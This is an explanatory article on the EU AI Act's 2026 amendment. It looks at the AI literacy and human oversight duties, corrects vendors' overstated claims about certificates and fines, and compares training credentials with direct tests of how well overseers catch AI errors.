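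Under the 2026 amendment, the Commission's AI Office supervises AI systems built on their provider's own general-purpose model, and systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. It may impose the larger fines on the companies it supervises for breaching any applicable provision, including those not on the list. A company that sells a chatbot based on its own model could therefore be fined up to 3% of turnover for neglecting its staff's AI literacy. A company that merely uses the chatbot could be fined for this only if its country's law provides for a penalty.

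### What regulators ask for and what sellers claim

The Bundesnetzagentur states that companies can comply with Article 4 without any of the following:

- a certificate from an outside body
- a formal or standardised course
- a guaranteed level of literacy
- an AI officer
- regular advance checks by the authorities

The agency recommends that companies keep records of their AI literacy measures, including content, duration and participants. It warns that a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of a duty of care, particularly if it leads to harm. It suggests that training start with the basics of AI, then cover the systems the organisation uses, and then address particular roles. It advises companies to evaluate their measures regularly and to repeat training when the systems change.

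The Commission had taken the same position on certificates before the amendment. According to Inside Privacy, its published answers to common questions, which the National Law Review dates to May 2025, state that organisations need no certificate and can keep internal records of their training. The answers do set some minimum expectations. The law firm Sidley quotes the Commission as saying that asking staff to read a system's instructions for use may be insufficient in many cases, and that high-risk systems may call for extra measures.

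Some companies that sell AI services have overstated this duty. In April, *EU AI Act Article 4* (Hanby, 2026) announced that every employee needs AI literacy training "by Law". Hanby runs Iternal Technologies, which offers literacy programmes. Even the stricter version of Article 4 covered only people who deal with the operation and use of AI systems, and it required "measures", which did not have to be a course.

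Article 99(4) sets fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for breaches of the duties it lists, and Article 4 is not among them. The compliance website Annexa wrongly stated that Article 99(4) covers Article 4 and gave the maximum as €7.5 million or 1.5%. The Dutch site SAIG gave the right maximum but also counted Article 4 among the listed duties. Both published their accounts before the amendment took effect, but the old list did not include Article 4 either.

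Some vendors describe the Act without exaggeration. Provimedia's blog post *AI Literacy under Article 4 of the EU AI Act* quotes the Commission's statement that "there is no need for a certificate". MuchSkills correctly reports that Article 99, which covers penalties, does not list Article 4.

Sellers of credentials could reasonably argue, though they seldom do, that a certificate gives an employer some legal protection. If an employee's misuse of AI harms a customer, the employer may have to show a court that it took care, and a certificate from a respected issuer might persuade a judge more readily than an attendance list. Even so, the certificate's value in court would not show that the employee has become better at catching errors.

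### The missing standard

A harmonised standard is a technical standard that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request. A company that follows one may presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Following one is voluntary, but it is the easiest way for most companies to show compliance.

The Commission has requested standards for all the high-risk requirements on which it thinks companies need help, but the standards are late, which is a main reason for postponing Articles 14 and 26. No harmonised standard on human oversight appears to be ready for use. In the 2025 slides reproduced by the Council of the EU, the Commission promised to issue interim guidelines well before 2 December 2027 on the subjects with the longest delays. The amendment also requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Article 26, so deployers can expect some official explanation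 of "necessary competence".

The market for credentials will depend heavily on what the standard and the guidelines require. If they require documents, such as a training plan, a list of overseers and proof that each has attended a course, a certificate will be the natural way to comply, as with the checklist described by Langer and colleagues. If they require evidence of how often overseers catch wrong outputs and reject correct ones, a certificate will be of little use, and companies will have to test their overseers. The drafters could also compromise by requiring measurements only where a missed error could deprive someone of their health, job or liberty.

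### Which duties a certificate can help with

The table shows how the evidence on training bears on each duty. Article 14 binds the provider, but the deployer can best find out whether its overseers have the relevant abilities.

| Duty | What a short credential can document | What it cannot show | What a deployer could measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 4: support AI literacy | Attendance, or knowledge on the day of the exam | Better judgement at work | Judgements of right and wrong outputs by staff whom it randomly assigned to take the course now or later |
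| Article 14: understand the system and detect anomalies | Knowledge of how AI systems commonly fail | Detection of failures in this system, especially when it raises no alert | Share of planted failures that overseers notice, with and without an alert |
| Article 14: remain aware of automation bias | Ability to define the bias | Continued checking after hundreds of correct outputs | Wrong outputs accepted and correct ones rejected, early and late in a shift |
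| Article 14: interpret output | General knowledge of scores and probabilities | Understanding of this system's scores | Overseers' estimates of what a score means, compared with real outcomes |
| Article 14: override the output | Knowledge that overriding is allowed | Willingness to contradict a manager | Overrides in the logs, and how many were right |
| Article 14: intervene or stop | Knowledge of the procedure | Speed and success under pressure | Time taken to reach a safe stop in an unannounced drill |
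| Article 14: two-person check | Training of both reviewers | Independent judgement | How often both accept the same planted false match |
| Article 26: competence, training, authority and support | Training | Authority, support, and competence in the job | Catches and false alarms, time per output, and what happened after overseers asked for a stop |

Credentials are strongest in the second column, and they document the training element of Article 26 almost perfectly. Most of the measurements in the last column require the deployer to build something, such as a set of outputs with known answers. But the deployer could begin with the logs and the drill, which need little more than a spreadsheet and a stopwatch.

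### Realism about training, or a lost floor

The more favourable reading of the 2026 amendment is that it brought the law into line with what training can do. No study of doctors, pupils or office staff has found a short course that brings everyone to a reliable level, so a duty to reach that level could only have produced paperwork. An undefined duty backed by possible fines also encourages companies to buy certificates to protect themselves. On this reading, the amendment reduced that pressure and left companies free to choose training that fits their systems. AI Campus, a publicly funded German course provider, welcomed the change as a pragmatic adjustment in *EU AI Act* (2026).

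The opposing reading is that the amendment took away a minimum standard. The word "sufficient" allowed regulators and courts to ask whether staff knew enough for the particular system they were using. An employer who circulates a link to a free course once a year can now claim to be supporting literacy. The change matters most for systems that are not high-risk. If a law firm uses a chatbot to draft letters and sends a client wrong advice, Article 4 is the only part of the Act that deals with the competence of the person who approved the letter.

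The weakening of the literacy duty matters more because the oversight duty has been delayed. Deployers of hiring and credit systems would have needed competent overseers from August 2026 but now have until December 2027. Until then, the weakened literacy duty is the Act's only general rule about the competence of their staff.

It is unclear, however, whether the old standard was of much use. According to the Commission's answers, as quoted by SAIG, supervision and enforcement were due to begin on 2 August 2026, and the new wording arrived a few days earlier. The stricter duty had applied for almost 18 months without any authority able to enforce it. A few decisions might have made "sufficient" a useful test, or regulators might have kept asking for attendance lists. The delay to Article 26 and the exemption for systems already on the market seem more serious losses, because they remove duties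 that concern competence itself.

### What a regulator can see

The wording of Article 4 arguably makes little difference. Training leaves records that an inspector can read in an afternoon, such as names, dates and topics. Effective oversight leaves hardly any, because an error that the overseer missed is usually not recorded as an error. On this view, inspectors with limited time will check training whatever the law demands, and companies will supply what inspectors check, so a stricter duty would lead to more certificates rather than better overseers.

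The argument fits current practice, since the records that the Bundesnetzagentur recommends are mostly records of training. But oversight can be observed. Airports, for example, have set up systems that record how many planted threats each screener catches. A regulator could ask a deployer for equivalent figures. For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can also inspect premises, order companies to explain their systems and appoint outside experts, who could run the kind of test that Langer and colleagues propose.

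Cost is a better objection. A small firm might spend more on planting errors than on the AI system, and small firms' costs were one reason for softening Article 4. It would be sensible to limit such tests to high-risk systems, and to let providers or industry bodies build shared sets of outputs with known answers so that no employer has to pay for them alone.

Companies also have a reason not to test their overseers, because poor results are evidence against them. Under Article 99, the size of a fine depends partly on whether the infringement was negligent and what the company did to limit the harm. A company that found its overseers missing errors and cut their workload could expect some credit, but one that ignored the results would look worse than if it had never tested anyone.

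The Commission could address this in its guidelines on Article 26 by stating that a deployer's own tests count as good evidence of the "necessary competence" when it acts on the results, and that a training certificate alone does not. The guidelines could also protect honest test records from being used against a company that is correcting the problem. Without this kind of assurance, a cautious legal department will advise buying the certificates and skipping the tests.
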